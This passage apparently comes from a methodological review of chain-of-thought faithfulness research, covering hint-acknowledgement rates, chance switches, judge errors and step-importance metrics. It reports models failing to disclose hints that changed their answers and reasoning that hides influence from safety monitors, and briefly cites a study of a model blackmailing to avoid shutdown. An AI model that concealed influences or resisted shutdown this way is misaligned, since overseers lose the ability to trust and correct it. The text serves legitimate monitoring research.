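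These false positives raise the influence rate, so a model that ignores hints looks suggestible. They also usually lower the acknowledgement rate, because a model is unlikely to acknowledge a hint that didn't affect its answer.

### How chance switches change the acknowledgement rate

Let q be the share of switches that would have happened without the hint. Let F be the acknowledgement rate among the switches that the hint caused, which is what the researcher wants to know, and let m be the rate among the rest. The observed rate A is a weighted average of the two:

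A = (1 − q)F + qm

If F is 0.6, q is 0.4 and m is 0.1, then A is 0.36 + 0.04, or 0.40. The model acknowledges most of the hints that change its answer, but the researcher would conclude that it conceals most of them.

Subtracting m from both sides gives A − m = (1 − q)(F − m). Chance switches shrink the gap between F and m by a factor of 1 − q, much as noise in a proxy shrinks a slope. The observed rate is unbiased if m equals F and too high if m is larger than F. A high m is possible because a model may mention that a professor favours B and then work out the answer independently.

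Solving for F gives the correction:

F = (A − qm) / (1 − q)

In the example, this is (0.40 − 0.04)/0.6, which recovers 0.6. A researcher can estimate m from questions on which the model gives the hinted answer just as often without the hint. The result is sensitive to q. With the same A and m, F would be 0.48 if q were 0.2 and 0.85 if q were 0.6. If q were above two-thirds, F would exceed 1, which is impossible, so at least one input would have to be wrong.

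### Estimating q from repeated runs

Repeated rollouts of the unhinted question show how often the model gives the hinted answer anyway. Let p₀ be the probability of that answer without the hint and p₁ with it. The hint must have caused at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the hinted answers, so q is at most p₀/p₁. It equals p₀/p₁ if the hint never turns the model away from the hinted answer. In that case, a rise in the answer's probability from 10 to 25 per cent gives a q of 0.4.

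To estimate q for a whole test, the researcher can apply the switching rule to pairs of unhinted runs. If 30 per cent of hinted runs switch to the hinted option and 12 per cent of second unhinted runs switch to the same option, q is about 12/30, again 0.4.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a correction of this kind. It notes that nobody can tell whether the hint caused a particular answer, so it works with the share (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ instead. It then takes the rate at which a monitor detects the hint's influence from the chain of thought alone, and divides it by that share. This is the formula above with m set to zero. In the worked example it would give 0.67, slightly above the true 0.6.

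The correction needs many rollouts. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) applies it with four or eight samples per condition and skips questions on which the hint shows no positive effect. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25 per cent of the time with or without the hint. With four samples per condition, that option will appear more often with the hint than without it about a third of the time. In those cases the formula will attribute, on average, 83 per cent of the hinted answers to the hint, when the correct figure is zero. The study reports only test sets with an overall effect above 5 per cent, which gives some protection. *Efficient Reasoning Training* avoids the problem more directly by using 60 per cent of the samples to select questions and the other 40 per cent to calculate the result.

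Researchers can also design the test so that chance switches are rare. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints towards wrong answers on questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a method for putting a model's internal activity into words, runs each question five times with the hint and five times without. It drops questions on which fewer than four of the five answers agree. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the hinted answer, and the hint has no effect. A single pair of runs would produce a false switch 16 per cent of the time, and the four-of-five rule would reduce this to 0.5 per cent. But the rule discards most real effects of moderate size. If the hint raised the hinted answer from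 20 to 50 per cent, the question would count as influenced only 14 per cent of the time.

### Hints that shift probabilities

Hints often have such partial effects. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models hints of the form "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", and in other runs replaced the professor with a friend or a dog. They ran two of the models 500 times per question and hint, and the third 200 times. On average, a hint from a given source added about the same amount to the log-odds of the hinted answer whenever that answer's initial probability was between 10 and 90 per cent. The professor had the largest effect, and the friend and the dog had smaller, nearly identical effects.

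If hints work this way, q depends on how likely the model already was to choose the hinted answer. The table is for a hint that triples the odds of that answer and a model that acknowledges 60 per cent of the hints that change its answer and 10 per cent of the others.

| Hinted answer without the hint (per cent) | Hinted answer with the hint (per cent) | Share of switches due to chance (q) | Observed acknowledgement rate |
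|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 75 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 90 | 96 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

The model is equally open about its hints in every row, so a researcher who compared two sets of questions, or two models that guess differently, could easily mistake a difference in q for a difference in honesty. A weaker hint also raises q. If the hint in the top row multiplied the odds by only 1.5, q would be 0.70 and the observed rate would fall to 0.25.

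Guo and colleagues also tested whether models respond too strongly to hints, using a predictor whose accuracy they set themselves. A predictor that is right 25 per cent of the time on four-option questions does no better than guessing, so its answer should not move the model. Two of the models still moved towards its answer, even when the prompt said the predictor was never right. Noise in the evidence can't explain this, since the prompt stated the accuracy exactly.

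### Problems the model could sometimes solve

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, provide a direct check on switch labels. To get examples of unfaithful reasoning for evaluating detectors, including one based on removing steps, they gave maths problems to two small models. Whenever a model was wrong, they asked again with a note saying that the user thought the answer was X but wasn't sure, where X was the correct answer. If the model then gave that answer without referring to the note, they labelled it a hint-induced switch. This produced 185 switches for Llama 3.1 8B and 70 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

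They then gave the models the same problems again without the note. Llama solved 59 per cent of its labelled problems on one fresh attempt. Llama failed twice in a row on only 25 per cent of its labelled problems, and Qwen on only 29 per cent of its own.

As Angdembay and colleagues define it, the label records only that one sampled answer without the hint was wrong and another with the hint was right, which is true in every case. The label could still be wrong as a claim about cause, but a fresh attempt without the hint can't settle which labels are wrong in that sense, so it doesn't follow that 59 per cent of Llama's are. A successful attempt shows that the model can solve the problem alone, but not that it would have done so in the run where it saw the hint. Suppose a model solves a problem 59 per cent of the time alone and always solves it with the hint. The hint is then responsible for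 41 per cent of the correct hinted answers, even though a single fresh attempt will usually succeed.

The share of chance switches also depends on how often the model succeeds with the hint. If a model solved a problem 59 per cent of the time without the hint and 80 per cent with it, the share could be from 49 to 74 per cent, depending on how often the hint spoiled an answer that would have been right. The true q for Llama is probably large, but the 59 per cent figure doesn't measure it.

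The problems that Llama failed twice aren't the only genuine cases either. A model that solves a problem half the time will fail it twice in a row a quarter of the time. If Llama had the same 59 per cent chance of solving every labelled problem, it would have failed 17 per cent of them twice. It failed 25 per cent twice, so some problems were much harder for it than others.

Chance switches were probably common here because the hint named the correct answer, which a model tends to reach without help. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) deliberately uses correct hints because a model would rarely give a wrong hinted answer on its own, so a monitor could detect reliance on a wrong hint by comparing it with the answer, without reading the reasoning. That study uses greedy decoding (temperature zero), which limits random variation.

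Chance switches don't explain why Llama and Qwen so rarely mentioned the hint. Angdembay and colleagues discarded only three switches for referring to it, about 1 per cent of the total. Even if q were 0.74 and no chance switch mentioned the hint, the models would have mentioned fewer than 5 per cent of the hints that changed their answers.

### Chance switches among 10,276 influenced answers

Young's *Lie to Me* is a much larger test, with 12 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint named a wrong answer. Five types of text hint produced 10,276 switches, and Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

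Young set the temperature to zero, which limits chance switches but doesn't rule them out on commercial services. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, and Young reused that answer for every type of hint. If the answer was unusual for that model, it could create false switches for several types of hint. The 10,276 cases therefore contain less information than 10,276 independent cases would.

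A sixth type of hint gives a rough estimate of how often models switched to the wrong answer by chance. It added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. Models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3.1 per cent. If moving an answer to the top didn't make models less likely to choose it, chance would produce no more than about 186 switches in that many runs. The other hints used the same questions, baseline answers and wrong answers, so each would have had a similar number of chance switches.

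The last column of the table shows the result of removing 186 switches from each type and assuming that none of them contained an acknowledgement, which makes the correction as large as possible. Young does not make this calculation.

| What the hint refers to | Switches | Acknowledged (per cent) | Acknowledged after correction (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 50 |
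| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 59 |
| An answer key in formatting tags | 1,531 | 69.9 | 80 |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 83 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 84 |

The correction is largest for hints about an earlier answer, because they caused the fewest switches. Chance could explain only about a fifth of the gap between these hints and the unauthorised answer key. The correction would raise the overall rate from 70 to 77 per cent.

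Stronger hints may also help explain why Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8 per cent, is so much higher than the earlier 39 per cent. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. More explicit hints are easier to mention, and if they also cause more real switches, a smaller share of all switches is due to chance.

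### Errors in judging acknowledgement

Even if every switch were real, the acknowledgement rate would still depend on the classifier used to label whether the reasoning credits the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in 74.4 per cent. Adding a panel of three language models to review the cases without a keyword match raised this to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every case independently, found acknowledgements in 69.7 per cent, the figure given in *Lie to Me*.

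Random classifier errors have a predictable effect. If a classifier detects a share s of real acknowledgements and wrongly reports one in a share f of the other cases, the recorded rate is

f + (s − f)A

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true rate of 20 per cent is measured as 26 per cent, and a true rate of 80 per cent as 74 per cent. Random errors can therefore raise a low rate and reduce a high one. They narrow the differences between models but don't change the models' ranking if s and f are the same for every model.

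The models' ranking in Young's comparison depended on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the keyword search and panel, at 98.9 per cent, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The disagreements were also one-sided for some hints. For the professor's opinion hint, there were 883 cases where the keyword search and panel found an acknowledgement that Sonnet rejected, and only 2 where the reverse happened.

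Young attributes this to different definitions. A model might write that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the answer as the model's own work. For hints in formatting tags, Sonnet was often more lenient than the keyword search because it accepted indirect phrases, such as a reference to the "expected format". No humans labelled these cases, so the comparison can't show which classifier was more accurate.

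The definition also changes the effect of chance switches. Suppose a model mentions the professor and then reaches B by its own reasoning, so the hint didn't cause the switch. Such cases raise m under the keyword standard and may hide the chance switches, while Sonnet's standard counts them against the model even though its account is accurate.

A classifier can be accurate overall and still give a misleading rate. Zaman and Srivastava compared two language-model judges with their own labels for 100 switched answers. The published error rates imply that, by the human labels, 16 of the 100 chains of thought acknowledged the hint. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b marked 14 as acknowledging it, but only 5 of those were correct. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels in 87 cases, compared with 80 for gpt-oss-20b, but it marked only 5 as acknowledging the hint, 4 of them correctly. Despite its lower accuracy,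 gpt-oss-20b came closer to the true rate because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled.

The judge's errors would not cancel for a model that acknowledged hints more often. With the same error rates, using gpt-oss-20b as the judge would give an acknowledgement rate of only 23 per cent if the true rate were 60 per cent, and 31 per cent if every chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used this judge to find that small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of switches. The human labels suggest that this figure is roughly right for those models, but the judge could have produced a high figure for almost any model.

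### Reasoning that carries a hint without naming it

A hint can also influence an answer through a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint. Macar and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 each question 100 times with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer more than 10 percentage points more likely. With so many rollouts, few of these effects should be due to chance. For an answer that the model gives 30 per cent of the time, a hint with no effect would pass the threshold about 5 per cent of the time.

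For each problem, Macar and colleagues took one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its opening sentences after the original question, with the hint removed, and let the model continue 100 times. As they pasted in more sentences, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning" and think the hint biases many small decisions about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which models often write before they change their approach, appeared 30 per cent less often when a hint was present.

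The pasting experiment alone doesn't show that the hint shaped the reasoning, because Macar and colleagues chose chains of thought that ended at the hinted answer. An unhinted chain that ended there would probably also move the model towards that answer. The evidence that the hint had an effect comes from the 100 paired answers and the change in how often models wrote "Wait". The pasting experiment also shows that the text can produce the effect without the hint.

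Zaman and Srivastava separate the two routes with causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. To measure the direct effect, they add the hint to the prompt but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it, and see how much the probability of the hinted answer rises. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out but insert the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the hint. For example, if the hinted answer has a probability of 5 per cent with neither change, 25 per cent with the hint alone and 35 per cent with the hinted reasoning alone, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 30.

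With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. For Llama 3 8B, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets. These models used greedy decoding, so sampling noise didn't cause their changes of answer. But any added sentence can change the answer when the choice is close, and a control sentence that named no answer would show how often this happened.

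To test their view that many omissions are merely incomplete reporting, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several switched answers would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B with the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90 per cent with 16 answers. For hints in formatting tags, the chance barely rose as more answers were included.

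That 90 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. If each chain of thought had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would include at least one mention 89 per cent of the time, but someone monitoring a model usually has only one chain of thought to read. False positives accumulate in the same way. In the human check, gpt-oss-20b wrongly reported an acknowledgement in 11 per cent of cases. If its errors were independent, a judge with that error rate would report at least one false acknowledgement in 16 attempts 84 per cent of the time. The flat results for formatting tags show that false positives weren't that common for every hint, but false positives could still explain part of the rise for the professor's hint.

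### Influence that remains undisclosed

Some missing acknowledgements remain after all of these corrections. In Young's data, Seed-1.6-Flash switched 612 times, and Sonnet found no acknowledgement in 369 of those cases. The model was wrong on 28 per cent of questions without a hint, and Young chose each hinted answer at random from three wrong options, so an unhinted run should give that answer about 9.4 per cent of the time. That allows for at most about 234 chance switches. Even if all of them were among the 369, the model would have failed to acknowledge at least a third of the hints that changed its answers. The keyword search and panel found slightly fewer acknowledgements for this model than Sonnet did, so the result doesn't depend on Sonnet's stricter definition.

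The evidence is even clearer for Gemma 3 4B. Zaman and Srivastava put a randomly chosen answer, different from the model's own, in formatting tags on one set of 2,376 science questions. Gemma switched to that answer 2,282 times, so chance could explain almost none of the switches, and the judge found an acknowledgement in only 10 cases. If the judge missed two-thirds of real acknowledgements, as it did in the human check, the true rate would still be below 2 per cent. For this type of hint, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect one, so much of the influence did not pass through the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that such hints encourage models to justify an answer they have already been given.

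Nudged reasoning is harder to classify. The written steps affect the answer, so the model didn't ignore them. But a reader who sees only those steps, such as a safety monitor looking for outside influence, can't tell that a professor's opinion influenced them.

Users who read only the final answer may see even fewer references to the hint than a monitor that reads the reasoning. Young's keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

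## Measuring whether reasoning steps matter

Anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought needs to know which steps affected the answer. To estimate one step's effect, a researcher deletes or alters the step, lets the model continue from there, and compares its answers with those it gives when the step is intact.

Suppose a model working on a word problem writes "so each box holds 12 apples". A researcher runs the model 10 times from just after that sentence, and 10 times from the same point with the sentence removed. If the model reaches its original answer in 8 of the first 10 runs and 5 of the second 10, the sentence's estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

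With n rollouts in each arm and true answer rates p₁ and p₀, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n]

For rates near one half, the standard error is about 0.22 with 10 rollouts per arm, 0.10 with 50 and 0.07 with 100. The apples estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. The standard error is smaller when the model nearly always gives the same answer. At a rate of 95 per cent, it is 0.10 with 10 rollouts per arm and 0.03 with 100. Precise estimates require many runs, since 100 rollouts at each of 144 sentences is more than 14,000 runs for one chain of thought.

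### How noise lowers correlations and raises averages

A researcher might test whether people can spot the important steps by correlating their ratings with the estimated effects. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 and answer rates are near one half. With 10 rollouts per arm, the true variance is 0.01 and the noise variance is 0.05, so the reliability is 0.17 and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.24. With 100 rollouts per arm, it would appear as 0.49. This is ordinary attenuation, which a researcher who knows the reliability can correct.

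The same noise has the opposite effect on an average of absolute effects. Some steps push a model towards its final answer and others push it away, so researchers often drop the sign to stop them from cancelling, but this also stops the errors from cancelling. The table shows the average absolute effect a researcher would record for steps with three different true effects, again with answer rates near one half.

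| True effect of the step | 10 rollouts per arm | 50 rollouts per arm | 100 rollouts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With 10 rollouts per arm, a useless step looks almost the same as one that shifts the answer rate by 10 percentage points. Suppose three steps in a 100-step chain each shift the rate by 30 points and the rest do nothing. The true average effect is 0.9 points, but the researcher would measure 18 points with 10 rollouts per arm and 6 with 100. The measured averages would be nearly the same for a model that ignored its reasoning.

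Counting only the steps with a statistically significant effect reintroduces the bias towards classifying steps as "ignored". With 10 rollouts per arm, a step with a true effect of 0.3 would pass the usual significance threshold only about 30% of the time.

One remedy is to estimate each effect twice from separate rollouts and multiply the two estimates. Because the errors are independent, the average product equals the average squared true effect. Another is to measure the noise directly by running the same test twice with nothing changed, which *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) recommends for studies of individual tokens. In that study, two identical batches of requests, sent seconds apart with the same random seeds, disagreed on 9 to 23 per cent of the estimated effects. The discrepancies seemed to average zero, so they should do little harm to studies that average over many tokens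 and rollouts, unless the researcher takes absolute values before averaging.

### The True Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, avoid rollouts by reading the model's probabilities. They stop the chain of thought after a given step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer the model reached with its full reasoning. They then change the numbers in the step by up to 3 in either direction, or delete the step if it has no numbers, and record the probability again.

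They make this comparison once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The first comparison tests whether the model's answer depends on the step, and the second tests whether the step can lead the model to the answer without much help from the others. The True Thinking Score is the average of the two absolute changes in probability. If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90 with intact context and from 0.40 to 0.10 with altered context, the score is (0.05 + 0.30)/2 = 0.175.

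Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. A few steps had very large effects. For a 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, the average score was about 0.03, but 2.3 per cent of steps scored above 0.7.

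These results involved no rollouts, so sampling noise can't explain them. Incidental effects of a clumsy edit would raise the score and make fewer steps look decorative. The threshold of 0.005 would not work with rollouts. Even with 100 rollouts per arm and answer rates near one half, sampling noise would make about 94 per cent of steps with no effect show a change larger than that.

A step can also score low for reasons other than the model ignoring it. Probability cannot exceed 1, so a step that raises the model's confidence from 99.6 to 99.99 per cent adds 3.7 to the log-odds but only 0.004 to the probability. The model may also recognise the altered step as wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression and then checks the result. Garbling the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion. The model may have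 ignored the check, or it may have trusted the correct derivation before it over the garbled algebra.

Two further results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that the score measures something real. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super's steps all at once, its accuracy fell little, but it dropped quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. They also calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on high- and low-scoring steps, and added it to the activity on an altered step that the model had been ignoring. At the most effective layer, this made a Qwen model switch to a wrong answer in 55 per cent of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4 per cent for a random change of the same size.

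However, pruning doesn't measure how the removed steps influenced the steps that remain. The model may have written the remaining steps only because of the ones that were removed. For example, a failed attempt can lead a model to the right method even if it adds nothing once that method is written down. To measure this influence, researchers have to let the model write the rest of its reasoning again.

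### Thought Anchors

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues resample a model's reasoning 100 times at each sentence. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four, which would give 20, but this is wrong because the first digit needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence it decides to convert the number to decimal. Resampling shows that accuracy rises sharply at that sentence, and from there the model usually reaches the correct answer, 19. A test that forces an immediate answer misses this rise because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

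Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of answers the model gives with the sentence and the distribution it gives after writing something with a different meaning in its place. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. It can't be negative, so noise raises it, just as noise raises the absolute value of an effect. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts in each arm, a useless sentence will score about 0.01 on average, or about 0.055 if only 10 of the replacements differ enough in meaning to count. With five possible answers, the figures are 0.04 and 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than 10 usable replacements.

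The main finding is that sentences that set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step matter more than those that recall facts or calculate. Uneven numbers of usable replacements are unlikely to have produced this pattern, because calculations had fewer than plans did, and the resulting noise should have inflated the scores for calculations more. A sentence's position is harder to rule out as a cause, because more answers are still possible early in a chain, which adds noise to the scores of the types of sentence that tend to come early.

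The ranking also depends on the definition of importance. When the researchers forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations had the largest effects. Resampling instead attributes most of the importance to the plan, because a model that already has a plan will usually do the calculation even if a particular sentence is removed.

Bogdan and colleagues draw a conclusion about which kinds of sentence matter. They don't estimate what share of sentences matter, and their data would give a poor estimate because of how they chose the sample. They used 20 chains of thought from 10 problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and left out every sentence after the point where more than 98 per cent of rollouts gave the same answer. Zhao and colleagues keep such late steps, which can easily score near zero because the answer is already settled.

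### Deleting one sentence at a time

Another test takes less compute because it needs only one new answer for each deleted sentence. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used it in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removing single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models and counting how often the answer changed. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, the answer changed after 0.1 per cent of deletions. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was between 74 and 88 per cent on five of six tasks. They conclude that o4-mini genuinely reasons and that GPT-5.4's reasoning on this task is decorative.

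Random changes in the answer would raise these rates, so noise can't explain GPT-5.4's low rate, but redundancy can. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences making the same judgment, and any one of them was enough to recover the answer. The rate also depends heavily on the material. On synthetic tasks, deletions changed Claude Opus's answer 3 per cent of the time when the text contained one clear cue and 35 per cent when it contained conflicting cues.

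The high figure for o4-mini is odd for a different reason. On the film reviews, deleting one sentence changed its answer 88 per cent of the time, and showing it one sentence alone recovered the answer only 1.6 per cent of the time. With two possible labels, a model guessing at random would match its original answer about half the time. A likely explanation is that many responses contained no usable label and were counted as changes. If so, the test mostly measured whether the model would answer at all from damaged reasoning.

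Removing one reasoning step can have far less effect than removing the whole chain. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on school maths problems was 96 per cent with written reasoning and 2 per cent without, but deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4 per cent of the time. The 2 per cent may be misleadingly low, because the model also scored no more than 3 per cent on the film reviews without reasoning, far worse than guessing. But even if reasoning improved accuracy much less, single steps could still seem to do nothing, as long as the model can recover from losing any one of them.

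### A score that points the wrong way

Angdembay and colleagues found that higher step-removal scores did not indicate more faithful reasoning, as they are meant to. Noise alone would have weakened this relationship but kept its direction, so noise is not the main problem with these tests. They used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Its step-removal score is the average absolute change in the probability of the model's answer when each step is deleted in turn.

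They evaluated the score by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, counting ties as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. On 633 chains from two small models, the step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.349 (95 per cent interval 0.305 to 0.389), so the unfaithful chain scored higher in about 65 per cent of pairs.

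Random noise of equal size in both groups can only move an AUROC towards 0.5. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, noise that doubles their variance lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.72, and no amount of noise lowers it below 0.5. By the same reasoning, if half the variance within each group in this study were noise, the noise-free AUROC would be 0.29, even further in the wrong direction.

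However, the noise may differ between the two groups. The score averages absolute changes, so any sampling noise would raise it most for chains whose answers are uncertain, and those may be the unfaithful ones. With 10 rollouts per arm, this could add as much as 0.18 to one group's score and almost nothing to the other's. An inversion produced this way would be a systematic error, though it would shrink with more rollouts.

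The inversion came mainly from problems the models answered correctly, where the AUROC was 0.333. On wrong answers it was 0.470, too close to 0.5 to distinguish from chance. Among correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful chains and 0.405 for chains that the labellers considered after-the-fact justifications.

### Steps that a model can rebuild

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while one that justified a predetermined answer can't. Suppose deleting a step would lower the probability of the answer by d if the model couldn't replace the step, and the model replaces it a fraction r of the time. The measured effect is then (1 − r)d. A capable model with d = 0.8 and r = 0.9 would score 0.08, while a rationalising model with d = 0.4 and r = 0.2 would score 0.32, so the model that depends more on the content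 of its reasoning would get the lower score.

The factor 1 − r shrinks the effect much as low reliability shrinks a slope. But it isn't noise, and more rollouts would only estimate the reduced effect more precisely. Du and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a model evaluates a logical expression made of "and", "or" and "not". A step that evaluates part of the expression is logically necessary, since a different value there could lead to the wrong answer. But if the model can reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning, the step's measured importance is exactly zero.

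A model can restate an idea after the sentence expressing it is removed, which hides that sentence's effect. To measure how much this matters, Macar and colleagues removed a sentence, let the model continue, and removed the same idea again whenever it returned. They call the number of removals needed the sentence's resilience. They tested this on a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. With ordinary resampling, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. In runs from which an idea had completely disappeared, sentences that set out a plan had larger effects, and statements about self-preservation had almost none. Noise can only raise this measure, so the near-zero values for self-preservation are credible.

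The large effects of plans are harder to interpret. If the model never returns to a plan to send a threatening email during a run, it very likely decided against blackmail in that run. Selecting such runs will therefore make the plan look important even if something else caused the decision.

Editing reasoning steps by hand can also make them seem less important than they are. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. The handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text in 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with 11.4 per cent for sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point. The handwritten sentences also changed the final decision much less. The randomly altered numbers used for the True Thinking Score may similarly have less effect because the model wouldn't have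 written them, though Macar and colleagues tested decisions, not arithmetic.

Angdembay and colleagues found the inversion again in their hint test, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This is weaker support than it seems, because they took their faithful examples from problems the models had already solved without a hint, where rebuilding should be easiest. The hint labels also include some switches that would have happened by chance. Rebuilding is still a plausible but unproven explanation of the inversion.

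### Tests against constructed explanations

Human labels may be wrong, since people can't see what produced an answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava construct explanations whose faithfulness they know in advance. For example, they give one copy of a model the false information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should say no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher.

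The table shows how often it did for two of the four tasks. In the counting task, the model counts the items in a list that belong to a category.

| What the test does to the reasoning | Fact checking, Qwen 2.5 7B | Fact checking, Gemma 2 9B | Counting, Qwen 2.5 7B | Counting, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Inserts a mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
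| Replaces it with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrases it | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Paraphrasing was the only test to score above 0.5 on all four tasks with both models, and it beat chance by a statistically significant margin in only five of those eight cases. On the same task, replacing the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation 82 per cent of the time for one model and 28 per cent for the other. Equal random noise can't produce a rate as low as 28 per cent. Failed edits are also an unlikely cause in the fact-checking task, because the supposedly faithful explanation was nearly always less surprising to the model than the unfaithful one, which suggests that the model had accepted the false information. Edits for the analogy task often failed by this standard, so its results are weaker evidence about the metrics.

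Zaman and Srivastava also report values close to zero for metrics that record only whether the answer changed. For example, the yes-or-no version of inserting mistakes scored 0.074 on fact checking with Qwen. These values are probably low because such a coarse measurement produces many ties, not because the metrics tend to score unfaithful explanations higher. The formula gives credit only when the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so if 85 per cent of pairs tied and the rest split evenly, the result would be about 0.075.

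*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports another case in which a measure of faithfulness ranked models wrongly. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged 89 per cent of the hints that changed its answer, compared with 54 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The study then blocked each model's access to its own reasoning while it gave its answer, and measured how far the answer probabilities moved. They moved less for Qwen, which would make it the less faithful model. A score based on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the reasoning matched the judges' order. With only two models, however, a random score would match it half the time. Acknowledging a hint also differs from relying on written reasoning, so the judges' results and the blocking test could legitimately disagree.

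### Scoring only correct answers

Some studies apply a faithfulness test only to problems that the model answered correctly. This introduces an error that has nothing to do with how well the test measures faithfulness. Let A be 1 if the model passes the test on a given problem and 0 if it fails, and let C be 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. With E standing for an average over all problems, the pass rate among correct answers is E[AC]/E[C]. It differs from the overall pass rate by

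E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The difference is zero if passing is unrelated to being correct, or if the model gets every problem right.

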